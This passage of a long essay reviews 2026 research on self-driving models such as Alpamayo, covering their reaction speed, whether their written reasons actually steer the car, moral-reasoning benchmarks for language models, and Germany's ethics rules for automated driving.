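The Jetson Thor is a compact Nvidia computer for use inside machines, so hardware clearly makes a big difference. But hardware doesn't explain the gap between 99 and 717 milliseconds, because both measurements used the same type of graphics card. The gap isn't due to longer text, because the reasons in the slower test averaged about 16 tokens, while Nvidia timed one of 40. It isn't due to the change of version either, since Li and colleagues measured 704 milliseconds for the released version of Alpamayo-R1.

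The most likely explanation is the size of the model. Nvidia doesn't give the size of the model that took 99 milliseconds, but many of its experiments used one with half a billion parameters. Each token took under 2 milliseconds in Nvidia's test and about 18 in the other, as one would expect if the second model were much larger. The released models also process four cameras, whereas Nvidia's experiments mostly used two. Software also makes a difference, since more efficient code alone cut the 717 milliseconds to 513.

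FlashDrive saves the rest by avoiding repeated work. The model uses the last four images from each camera. It has already processed three of them, so FlashDrive processes only the newest. A small helper model predicts the next eight tokens of the reason at once, and the main model checks them and keeps five or six on average. FlashDrive also skips half of the steps that refine the trajectory, because those steps change it little, and stores many of the model's numbers at lower precision.

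With these shortcuts, the error of the best of six trajectories rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In 100 simulated scenes, the car had fewer collisions and left the road less often, but it was in the wrong lane slightly more often.

If a child stepped out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, Alpamayo could brake in time if it took 151 milliseconds to respond, but not if it took 717. So a model can now write a reason and still react to an emergency if the car has a powerful enough computer.

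The reason is only sixteen tokens long, about a dozen words, and follows such a regular pattern that a tiny helper can guess most of the tokens. That is enough to name the lorry and say which way to go, but not to compare two options or ask whether a rule makes sense in this case. At FlashDrive's best speed, writing a 200-token paragraph would take about 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 8.5 metres. It would probably take longer in practice, because a real argument would be harder for the helper to guess. The car would have time for this while following a cyclist, but not while approaching the child.

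### Whether the sentence moves the car

A direct way to test whether a written reason affects how a car drives is to change the reason and see what the car does. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST did this with Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its reason, replaced the text, and had the model compute a trajectory from the same images.

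In some trials the researchers deleted the reason or replaced it with a row of dots. In others they changed its meaning by swapping in a decision from another scene, negating the decision with a fixed phrase, or having a language model rewrite it so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". Any change of wording might disturb a neural network a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they blanked out the cameras.

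The table gives the average shift in the trajectory, in metres. ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings.

| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replaced by dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Swapped | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
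| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the reason affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. They seem to need some text in that position, but its content makes little difference. Alpamayo-R1 reacted to the rewritten decision but barely to the other two changes of meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, and even then the effect was 14% to 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras.

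Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but blanking the cameras is a harsh standard of comparison. A car that can't see anything may plan to stop or drive straight on, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path only a metre or two. Rewriting the reason shifted the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane, so the reason has some influence on this model.

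It's also unclear how much the written reasoning should influence the driving. If the images show a lorry on the right and somebody has changed the sentence to "nudge right", a safe car should ignore the sentence, as Waymo's cars are supposed to ignore bad advice from remote staff. A model that always followed its text would be faithful to its stated reasoning, but dangerous whenever the text was wrong. However, the more the car relies on the images alone, the less the text explains its driving.

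The team also left the reasons unedited and checked whether the trajectory ended on the side the reason stated. On one set of recordings, AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

The measurement may partly explain Alpamayo's apparently poor result. Nvidia's list defines a nudge as a temporary movement, after which the car returns to its place in the lane. A car that moves left round a lorry and returns could finish slightly to the right of where it started. The car's greatest sideways movement would have been a fairer measure.

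AutoVLA's driving nearly always agreed with its stated reasons, yet changing the meaning of those reasons had little effect on the driving. The reasons and the driving probably both come from the same images. A passenger describing the road ahead would also agree with the driver most of the time without touching the wheel. Nvidia's reward for matching has the same weakness, because it checks whether the stated reasons and the trajectory agree, but not whether the reasons led to the trajectory.

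In a last test, the team used an image editor to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the text depends on what is in the picture, but the trajectories didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

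The KAIST paper and Nvidia's give different accounts of how Alpamayo-R1 was trained. According to the KAIST team, it learned only by imitation, and Alpamayo 1.5 was the first to receive reinforcement learning as well. *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning as the third stage of training and reports its benefits at length. Both accounts could be right, because the KAIST team tested the model that Nvidia released to the public, while Nvidia measured those benefits on its half-billion-parameter version. If so, Alpamayo-R1's weak results are not much evidence about whether rewarding a match works. Alpamayo 1.5's greater sensitivity to meaning would be slight evidence that it does, although the two models may differ in other ways.

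### Naming the right cause

Even a written reason that controlled the car would be of little use if it named the wrong cause. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which things in a street matter. In its example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, where a pedestrian is standing by the crossing and another car is parked at the side. The green light is an active cause, because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is a dormant cause, who doesn't affect the car now but would if they stepped out. The parked car is a distractor, which is easy to see but irrelevant.

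The 7,285 questions cover real scenes from Boston and Singapore. Some are about what is influencing the car, and others are about what it would do if the light turned red, or whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Claude drafted the analysis of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. A later check of 365 questions found errors in fewer than 1%.

Ten driving models and three general-purpose ones took the test, on which guessing would give 45.8%. The highest score, 70.6%, came from Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family on which Nvidia built Alpamayo. Four models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5, which scored 36.9%.

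Alpamayo scored lower than it would have by guessing, so a loss of common sense from learning to drive can't fully explain the result. Chembu and colleagues counted any answer that their software couldn't read as wrong, and Nvidia trained Alpamayo to write one sentence about its next move, not to answer test questions. The images also came from unfamiliar cameras and were taken half a second apart. The low score shows that the model can't reliably answer questions about causes, which matters to anyone who wants to question it after an accident. It is weaker evidence about what the model takes into account when it drives.

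The trajectories support this more cautious reading. For 1,000 of the questions, the team worked out what path the car should take if the scene changed as described, such as the light turning red. Alpamayo 1.5 came second closest to these paths among the models tested, but its average error of 2.7 metres on questions about a change to the present scene is still large.

Across all 13 models, those with better answers showed little tendency to drive better. The correlation between a model's score on the questions and the error in its ordinary trajectories was −0.1, where 0 means no relationship. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Still, a high score clearly doesn't guarantee good driving, or good driving a high score. ORION, for example, answered 57% of the questions correctly but had the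 largest trajectory errors of the 13 models.

Dormant causes are the most relevant to moral decisions. The woman the Cruise car hit became a dormant cause when she walked out of its lane. Alpamayo 1.5 answered only 31% of the questions about dormant causes correctly, and all the models together averaged below 50%.

### Rewarding consistent reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train a driving model to give more faithful reasons. They first used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even when its reason was no better or didn't fit the scene. This suggests that some of the improvement in its driving didn't depend on the reasons it wrote.

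They then built a second model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a trajectory. Pinocchio checks whether the description matches the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the trajectory is consistent with both the decision and the justification. If the driving model describes a cyclist and writes that it should slow down, but then plans to accelerate, it fails the last check.

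Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini. Those labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases. During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a higher score when Pinocchio rated its steps as consistent.

On German roads, which the model hadn't seen in training, 61% of its outputs passed every check. The figure was 43% when the team rewarded only accurate trajectories, and 57% when they had a language model compare its reasons with reference answers, much as Nvidia does. The trajectories were about 4% less accurate than with the reward for accuracy alone. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, although the team used Gemini both to train Pinocchio and to judge the final results, so some of the improvement may only reflect Gemini's biases.

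To test whether consistent reasons help in emergencies, the team used Gemini to add hazards to images of 66 scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles coming the wrong way. They counted how often a model both recognised the hazard in its text and responded to it for that reason. Their model did so in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%), a difference of only two scenes that the team describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. The models' paths differed more clearly, responding to the hazard in 32% of scenes for the team's model and 15% for Alpamayo. The artificial images may have hurt both models' performance, but neither result suggests that either model can reason its way through an emergency.

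Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing all the checks doesn't prove faithfulness. A model could decide from the images and then write reasons consistent with its decision. To rule that out, someone would have to change the reasons and see whether the driving changes, as the KAIST team did.

### Learning from reasons without waiting for them

Models trained with the text drive better, which is puzzling if the text has so little influence on the driving. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) suggests that learning to write reasons may change how a model processes the images, which could improve the trajectory even if the model never uses the reasons it writes.

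To test this, they trained three versions of the same model on 3.8 million driving events. The first was not trained to write reasons. The second, like Alpamayo, wrote a reason each time and used it to plan the trajectory. The third, TacitVLA, was also trained to write reasons, but its trajectory planner had no access to them, so it can skip writing them when driving.

They then let all three drive in 441 simulated scenes:

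| | No reasons | Reasons before acting | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Collisions that were the car's fault | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Kilometres per at-fault collision or road departure | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Latency | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

TacitVLA had the same overall score as the version that wrote out its reasons first, and took less than half the time. A car at 50 km/h travels two metres in the time saved. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to generate the reasoning is enough, and that the model doesn't need to write it out each time. They found similar results on three sets of robot tasks.

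The overall score supports them, but the collision and distance figures are less clear. TacitVLA's results on both were closer to those of the version without reasons. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but these measures matter most to other people on the road. Writing a reason first may still prevent a few collisions, but testing this would take more scenes.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, similarly suggests that written reasoning may be most useful as a "training-time scaffold", which a model can learn from and later do without. A learner driver likewise says "there's a bus, someone might step out from behind it", and after a few years slows down for buses without saying anything.

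That is valuable, but it is a learned habit, not real-time ethical reflection. If TacitVLA's result holds up, much of what looks like deliberation in these models is a by-product of good training. Such a model could still write a reason while the car carries out the plan, which Lu and colleagues mention as a way to make the model easier to understand. But Moor's test would then fail, because people would be judging the car by justifications that had no part in its decisions.

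The experiment doesn't show that deliberation is useless, because it covers scenes in which a quick response was usually good enough. Tang and colleagues point out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car are very different in language but call for the same action, avoiding them. If a self-driving car can't avoid both, the difference matters because somebody may be sitting in the stalled car. A few hundred ordinary traffic scenes will rarely test whether a model uses that difference. How good language models' moral judgements are when they have time to write them out is a separate question.

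Text was also essential in some of the robot tasks. In one, a robot had to press a button a certain number of times, but the camera image didn't show how many times it had already pressed it. Without written notes, the robot succeeded in 8% of attempts. With TacitVLA, which wrote a note of each step while the robot was moving so that the writing didn't delay the next decision, it succeeded in 74%.

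The driving version keeps no such notes and starts afresh each time. Yet several failures on real streets involved something the cameras no longer showed. The note "a woman was in front of the car and has disappeared" would have helped the Cruise car, and "this is the third dark traffic light in a row" would have helped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Such a note would take a fraction of a second to write, and in both cases the cars were standing still when they needed it.

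## Language models judging driving dilemmas

Alpamayo can write about a dozen words before it has to steer. Somebody could instead describe a situation on the road to a language model and set no time limit for deciding what the car should do. Researchers have tested how good such judgements are, but few of their test cases involve driving.

### Closeness to the Moral Machine's visitors

The Moral Machine website, whose visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare, provides a human average to compare models with. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 such dilemmas into words for 75 versions of language models, which ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. For each of nine features, such as age or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, Takemoto calculated how much the feature changed a model's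 chance of sparing someone. The distance between a model and the website's visitors is then:

distance = √(sum over the nine features of (model's effect − visitors' effect)²)

Visitors spared the young more often than the old by 49 percentage points, or 0.49. A model with a gap of 0.79 that matched the visitors on the other eight features would be at a distance of 0.30 from them. A model that was off by 0.10 on all nine features would be at the same distance, so the measure doesn't show whether a model disagrees seriously on one feature or slightly on all of them.

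Larger models were closer to the visitors, but the distance shrank slowly with size. It scaled as size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation in distance, and Takemoto relied on estimates for the sizes of the GPT and Claude models.

Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, and small models gained the most. Takemoto's fitted formula predicts that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no benefit at around 500 billion. This matters for cars because Alpamayo 1.5 has only 10 billion parameters. A car could make up for a small model by letting it reason for longer, but only when there is time.

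A model whose choices are close to the visitors' doesn't necessarily judge well. A model that gave no weight to age, as Germany's official guidelines require, would be at least 0.49 from the visitors' average, however sensible its other choices were. Most people also chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it, so a model can match the website's results and still differ from what many people want. Takemoto notes that the average comes mostly from Western countries and isn't a universal moral standard.

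Even a perfect match with public opinion wouldn't show that a model can reason. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares this with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their common mistakes, such as believing that division always makes a number smaller. Measuring a model's distance from public opinion is still useful for catching models with very strange values, such as preferring dogs to children.

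### Whether the reasoning is any good

MoReBench, a 2025 collection of moral dilemmas, tests the reasoning behind models' answers. Philosophers listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underestimated the models.

Zhu and Lazar first gave models the philosophers' task of writing a list instead of an essay. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They then had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the philosophers' criteria against the benchmark's instructions and Gemini 3.1 Pro review its changes. The two models judged 44% of the criteria too specific and rewrote them. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

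The first result is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a described dilemma, since an essay can be good without mentioning everything. The second is weaker evidence, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy, so rewriting them would have raised scores somewhat even if the old criteria were fair.

Four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, also listed 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points. If they do almost as well as the best models, the task may mostly measure the ability to list the standard considerations. For a car behind a school bus, these would include the children's safety, the law, and keeping out of the bus's way. Waymo's software had rules for stopping and for clearing the way, but ranked them wrongly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from how it weighed the considerations.

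Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, doubt that good moral language reflects moral reasoning. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and collected over 600 answers. Other language models sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at stage 1 want to avoid punishment, those at stage 4 follow society's rules, and those at stage 6 appeal to universal principles.

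About half of human answers typically fall at stage 4 and only a fifth at stages 5 and 6. By contrast, 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6, and model size made little difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers but not to reason like them. Some mid-sized models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, also gave higher-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage.

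That last finding is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. Two people at the same stage can choose opposite actions, so a choice doesn't clearly belong to any stage. High scores on every dilemma don't show a lack of reasoning, since a good moral philosopher would presumably get them too. Kasat and colleagues admit that their argument may be circular, because companies train models to use language much like what the top stages describe. Their results are a good reason not to trust a model just because it sounds principled, but they don't show that it isn't reasoning.

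A model may also contradict itself. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small models, Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four situations unrelated to driving. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child lies to comfort her. For each situation, the researchers wrote three questions in terms of duty, three in terms of consequences and three in terms of character. They translated the models' answers into formal logic, partly with Google's Gemini, and looked for contradictions within each set of three.

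They report contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure covers only the answers about duty in the dementia case, where seven of nine pairs were counted as contradictory. Their tables show 19 contradictions across all 108 pairs, or about 18%. Even this may be too high, because the questions in a set sometimes concern opposite actions. For example, one dementia question presents lying as a breach of duty, and another presents telling the truth as a breach of a different duty. Another supposed contradiction is between an answer that makes morality depend on motives and consequences and one that weighs honesty against harm, though many people would accept both.

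Their concern is still reasonable for driving. When a car is waiting behind a school bus, its software could query a model about whether the car is blocking the bus or whether a child might still cross. The first question may lead the model to favor moving and the second to favor staying still, even though the right decision is the same in both cases.

Kasat and colleagues think models are suspiciously uniform, whereas Nokhiz and colleagues think they are incoherent. Both could be right, because a model can use the same lofty style in every answer and still change its verdict when the question is reworded. Kasat and colleagues disagree more directly with Zhu and Lazar, who treat a thorough moral analysis as evidence of ability. Kasat and colleagues treat it as a learned style, and they suggest testing models on dilemmas where the most impressive argument supports the wrong action. For example,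 passing a bus to clear the way for an ambulance sounds nobler than waiting behind it, but it would be wrong if a child were crossing.

The best models in these three studies were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the models Takemoto tested, 95% came out in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better. The results for small models are still relevant, because a car can't easily carry the computers that the largest models need.

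### Driving by Confucian principles

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether moral principles change how a language model drives. Its system, CPW-Drive, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to drive a car on a simulated motorway. Once every simulated second, the model receives a written description of the car's speed and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, then chooses to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

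The principles come from 131 Confucian texts. A language model extracted keywords, and the researchers reduced them to ten principles, including benevolence, moderation, propriety and empathy. They also prepared 135 example scenes, each with the relevant principles, some reasoning and an action. Before every decision, the system retrieves the three examples most like the current scene. To find them, it compares vehicles in the two scenes in pairs:

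similarity = e^(−(Δx / 10)² − (Δy / 2.3)²)

Here Δx and Δy are the differences in the two vehicles' positions along and across the road, in metres. A vehicle 10 metres further ahead has a similarity of 0.37, and one in the next lane only 0.10. The system adds up these values and adjusts for the number of vehicles. It then repeats the comparison for where the vehicles would be a second later, and this second comparison counts for 30% of the final score.

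Bi and colleagues compared their system, CPW-Drive, with three earlier systems, DriveLikeAHuman, DiLu and LimSim++, all running on the same language model. They also tried several variations of CPW-Drive. Each version drove 200 runs of up to 30 simulated seconds at each of three traffic levels.

| Share of runs completed without a crash | Lightest traffic | Medium | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPW-Drive | 93% | 86% | 72% |
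| Best earlier system at each level | 85% | 63.5% | 47% |
| Examples without principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| Principles in the instructions, no examples | 92% | 82% | 69.5% |
| Examples without principles, told to be cautious | 93% | 76% | 55% |

Including the principles in the examples reduced the number of failed runs from 141 to 98 out of 600. This overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference in the densest traffic could be. The car also changed lanes 35% to 44% less often and drove slightly slower, at about 84% of the speed of the traffic around it instead of about 90%.

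It is less clear that the moral content made the difference, because a car in this kind of simulator can avoid crashes just by driving slowly. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a small language model completed 94% of its runs without a crash, but it never changed lanes and drove at close to the lowest speed on the paper's scale, even though it was told to keep to about 30 metres per second when that was safe.

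Bi and colleagues included the cautious version to rule out this explanation. That version drove much more slowly than CPW-Drive and did as well in the lightest traffic but far worse in the densest, so the principles seem to have done more than make the car drive cautiously. However, the researchers didn't test ten principles from another source, such as a driving instructor's handbook. Listing the Confucian principles in the instructions worked almost as well as the whole system, so any sensible reminder to be moderate and considerate might have had the same effect.

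In one published decision, the car is travelling at 78 km/h, with a vehicle 43 metres ahead in its lane and another only 4 metres ahead in the lane to the left. The model's output lists the Confucian principles of wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence as reasons to stay in its lane. A driver would make the same choice without them, because moving left would cause a crash. The simulated motorway also has no pedestrians, cyclists or school buses, so few moral questions arise.

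CPW-Drive still drives far worse than a human. It crashed about once every seven minutes in the lightest traffic and every 80 seconds in the densest. The simulator also paused for each decision, which took 20 seconds on average. At 78 km/h, a real car would travel more than 430 metres in that time.

### Noticing what matters

In all of these tests, a person or program had already put the situation into words. Kilov and colleagues (2025) call the effect of this "pre-highlighting". The writer picks out much of what matters morally before the model starts, by leaving out irrelevant details, using loaded verbs such as "steal", and ending with a question that signals a moral choice. For example, the sentence "A school bus has stopped to let children off, and the car behind wants to pass" mentions the children but omits the shop signs, the parked cars and the weather.

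To measure the effect, Kilov and colleagues had nearly 1,200 people compare answers from six models with answers from members of the public. Half judged answers to 12 published dilemmas, and the others judged answers to 12 new ones that had irrelevant details and no loaded language. On the published dilemmas, four models were better than the public at identifying what mattered, and none was worse. On the new ones, no model was better and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance of beating the human answer. The comparison somewhat favored the public, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma.

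Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to handle irrelevant information better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated story or somebody else's chat history, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical, the models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases.

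The researchers point out that a model that gave the same vague list every time would also pass this test. A model could also give the same list each time and still make different decisions. The unrelated stories came from another 2026 study, by Shaw and colleagues. According to Zhu and Lazar, that study found that emotional but irrelevant text could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

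A car faces much worse clutter than a few extra sentences, because even a cluttered description names every object in it, while a camera image contains no words. Zhu and Lazar also cite EgoNormia, a 2025 test in which models had to work out from first-person video what social norms required. Models that could process images did far worse than people. Current models may have narrowed that gap, but the tests with written cases can't show whether they have.

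The failures on real streets look easy to judge once someone has described them. If a language model were told that a woman had vanished from in front of the car just as a wheel went over something, it would probably advise against pulling over. The Cruise car had the data needed to produce that description, but its software never combined them.

A car could send its camera images to a large model and have it look for anything morally important. But the car can't wait for a slow answer about every image, so a faster system would have to decide when to consult the large model. That system would need enough common sense to recognise that something might be wrong. The Waymo car in Austin that asked remote staff about a school bus recognised this, but the cars that drove past buses without asking apparently did not.

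## The German rule on dilemmas and the dispute over machine judgement

A government might refuse to let cars make moral decisions even if they could recognise every situation that called for one. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to draw up ethical rules for automated driving, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* reports that they worked for ten months and tried out the cars. Their 20 rules appear in the transport ministry's (BMVI) *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

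### What the commission said about choosing between lives

Rule 8 concerns decisions between one human life and another. The commission says such a decision depends on the "actual specific situation", including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. Engineers therefore can't clearly standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, and software can't replace "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements".

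The commission supports this by pointing to German law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides whether the driver is culpable afterwards, considering the special circumstances. Engineers have to decide beforehand and for every car at once, so they can't write the court's leniency into a program.

This explains why people could object to a programmed answer, but a car whose brakes have failed must still take some path. The commission's main practical answer is to prevent such situations by keeping cars to streets they can handle, improving their brakes and programming them to drive defensively. Roff made much the same point about the decisions a car makes before anyone is in danger.

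Rule 9 limits what engineers may program for the accidents that remain. The software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It must not "offset" victims against one another, and people who take part in creating a risk must not sacrifice people who don't. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems to allow a form of offsetting.

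To explain the difference, the commission cites a 2006 judgment in which the German constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court objected that the state would have been treating the innocent passengers as mere instruments. The commission thinks a car's program can be different, because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write it. If the program lowers everyone's risk, it is in everyone's interest at the time it is written, including the people it later harms. Compulsory vaccination works the same way, since it protects the population but harms a few people nobody can identify in advance.

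The commission adds a condition, that the program must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". This is demanding, and the ethical version of the Munich planner fails it if it is read strictly. Compared with the standard planner, the ethical version reduced harm by 23% for its own car, 51% for other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users. A looser test would require only that no group end up worse off. The ethical version passes that test when compared with the standard planner, but not when compared with the selfish one, which did less harm to its own car and other vehicles. The looser test seems fairer, because cyclists face much more risk to begin with.

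The commission reached no full consensus on what a car should do when it can't save everyone and several people are already in imminent danger. It thought that choosing the fewest deaths would appear reasonable, but asked for more research. The Moral Machine's scenario of failed brakes may be such a case, so the best-known official rule on the dilemma leaves part of it open.

The commission was less strict about property. Rule 7 requires engineers to accept damage to property or animals if it prevents injury to people. The commission admits that this can go wrong, for instance if a damaged road tanker spills its oil or the damage brings down a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a workable rule that prevents most of the harm to an ideal one nobody can build. That argument is sensible, and somebody could also apply it to human lives. In TUM's interview, commission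 member Christoph Lütge gives the reason for treating people differently from property: "Human dignity is inviolable." The German constitution opens with the same principle.

### What German law took over

In 2021, Germany added rules for driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, set out to move these cars from trials to regular service, at first in defined areas. Section 1e of the Act requires the cars to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If endangering one person or another is unavoidable, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

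Parliament adopted rule 7 and the first part of rule 9. Section 1e doesn't contain the claim that machines are incapable of moral judgement, or any mention of how many people are in danger. German law therefore lets a car work out what to do in an emergency, so long as it ignores certain facts about the people involved.

Section 1e is stricter about everyday driving. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state. It then suggests manoeuvres to a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who decides whether to approve one. A driverless car stuck behind a parked van at a solid line would have to ask before crossing it. This gives the moral decision to someone with common sense, but as with Waymo's system in San Francisco, a supervisor can't answer hundreds of cars at once.

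These rules still govern driverless cars in 2026. The transport ministry's regulation on approving and operating them, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), was last changed by a law of 12 May 2026 and still covers cars in defined operating areas. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the digital industry's association, objects that adding neighbouring streets to an area can amount to a whole new approval. It also wants companies, not only individuals, to be allowed to act as technical supervisors. That would suit large fleets but could make it less clear who had approved a bad manoeuvre.

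A formula-based planner can easily comply with the ban on using personal characteristics. The Munich team left age and sex out of its harm score. It is harder to tell whether a learned model complies, because it could learn to steer away from children even if no one wrote a weight for age. Testers would have to test it on pairs of emergencies that differ only in the characteristics of the people involved.

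The ban also applies only when an accident is unavoidable. Before that, a good driver slows down for children because they are more likely to run out. A planner that constantly distributes small risks has no clear moment when ordinary driving ends and the emergency begins. Engineers could let it use age to predict what people will do but not to decide how much their lives count. That is a good distinction, but a neural network trained on whole drives may not keep the two uses apart.

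### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

Rule 8 resembles an older argument about morality. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody can reduce a reasonable moral outlook to a code. However carefully someone writes the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement always responds to the particular case and involves no general principles. A fact that supports an action in one situation may not support it in another. For example, an empty road ahead is normally a good reason to drive on, but it is no reason to pass a school bus with its stop arm out.

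McDowell's view goes beyond the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every exception in advance. He holds that even someone who knew all the facts about a situation couldn't always derive the right verdict from a code of rules.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this idea in 2015 against autonomous weapons, which choose their targets without a human operator. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs their argument:

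1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a complete list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also apply to driverless cars. But none of these three steps depends on the machine being a weapon, so if the argument is sound, it applies to driverless cars too.

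The blog post's main reply, to the first premise, is that programmers don't have to write down the principles because a machine can infer its own from a large set of examples. This is how Alpamayo learned when to cross a lane line, using recordings that annotators had kept or thrown out. McDowell was talking about rules that a person could state and apply. A trained network's billions of numerical settings aren't rules of that kind, even if they amount to a very long list of instructions.

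So the argument doesn't prove that no machine could ever judge morally, but it is still a good argument against relying on a rulebook alone. It also raises a problem for learned systems that the reply doesn't address. If nobody can write down all the right answers, an inspector can't check a car against them, and can only test it in a sample of situations and ask people what they think of the results.

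The second premise is also uncertain. The post calls it plausible, with the caveat "wouldn't bet my life on it". A car also needs only a small part of morality. McDowell's argument implies that a traffic code will sometimes give the wrong answer, but not that it will often. "Stay stopped while the stop arm is out" has very few exceptions, and a Waymo car that always followed it would have done better than the real ones did.

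### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would hold even if a machine always chose correctly:

1. Anyone who makes a decision about life and death should act for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, because it has no attitudes about what counts as a reason.
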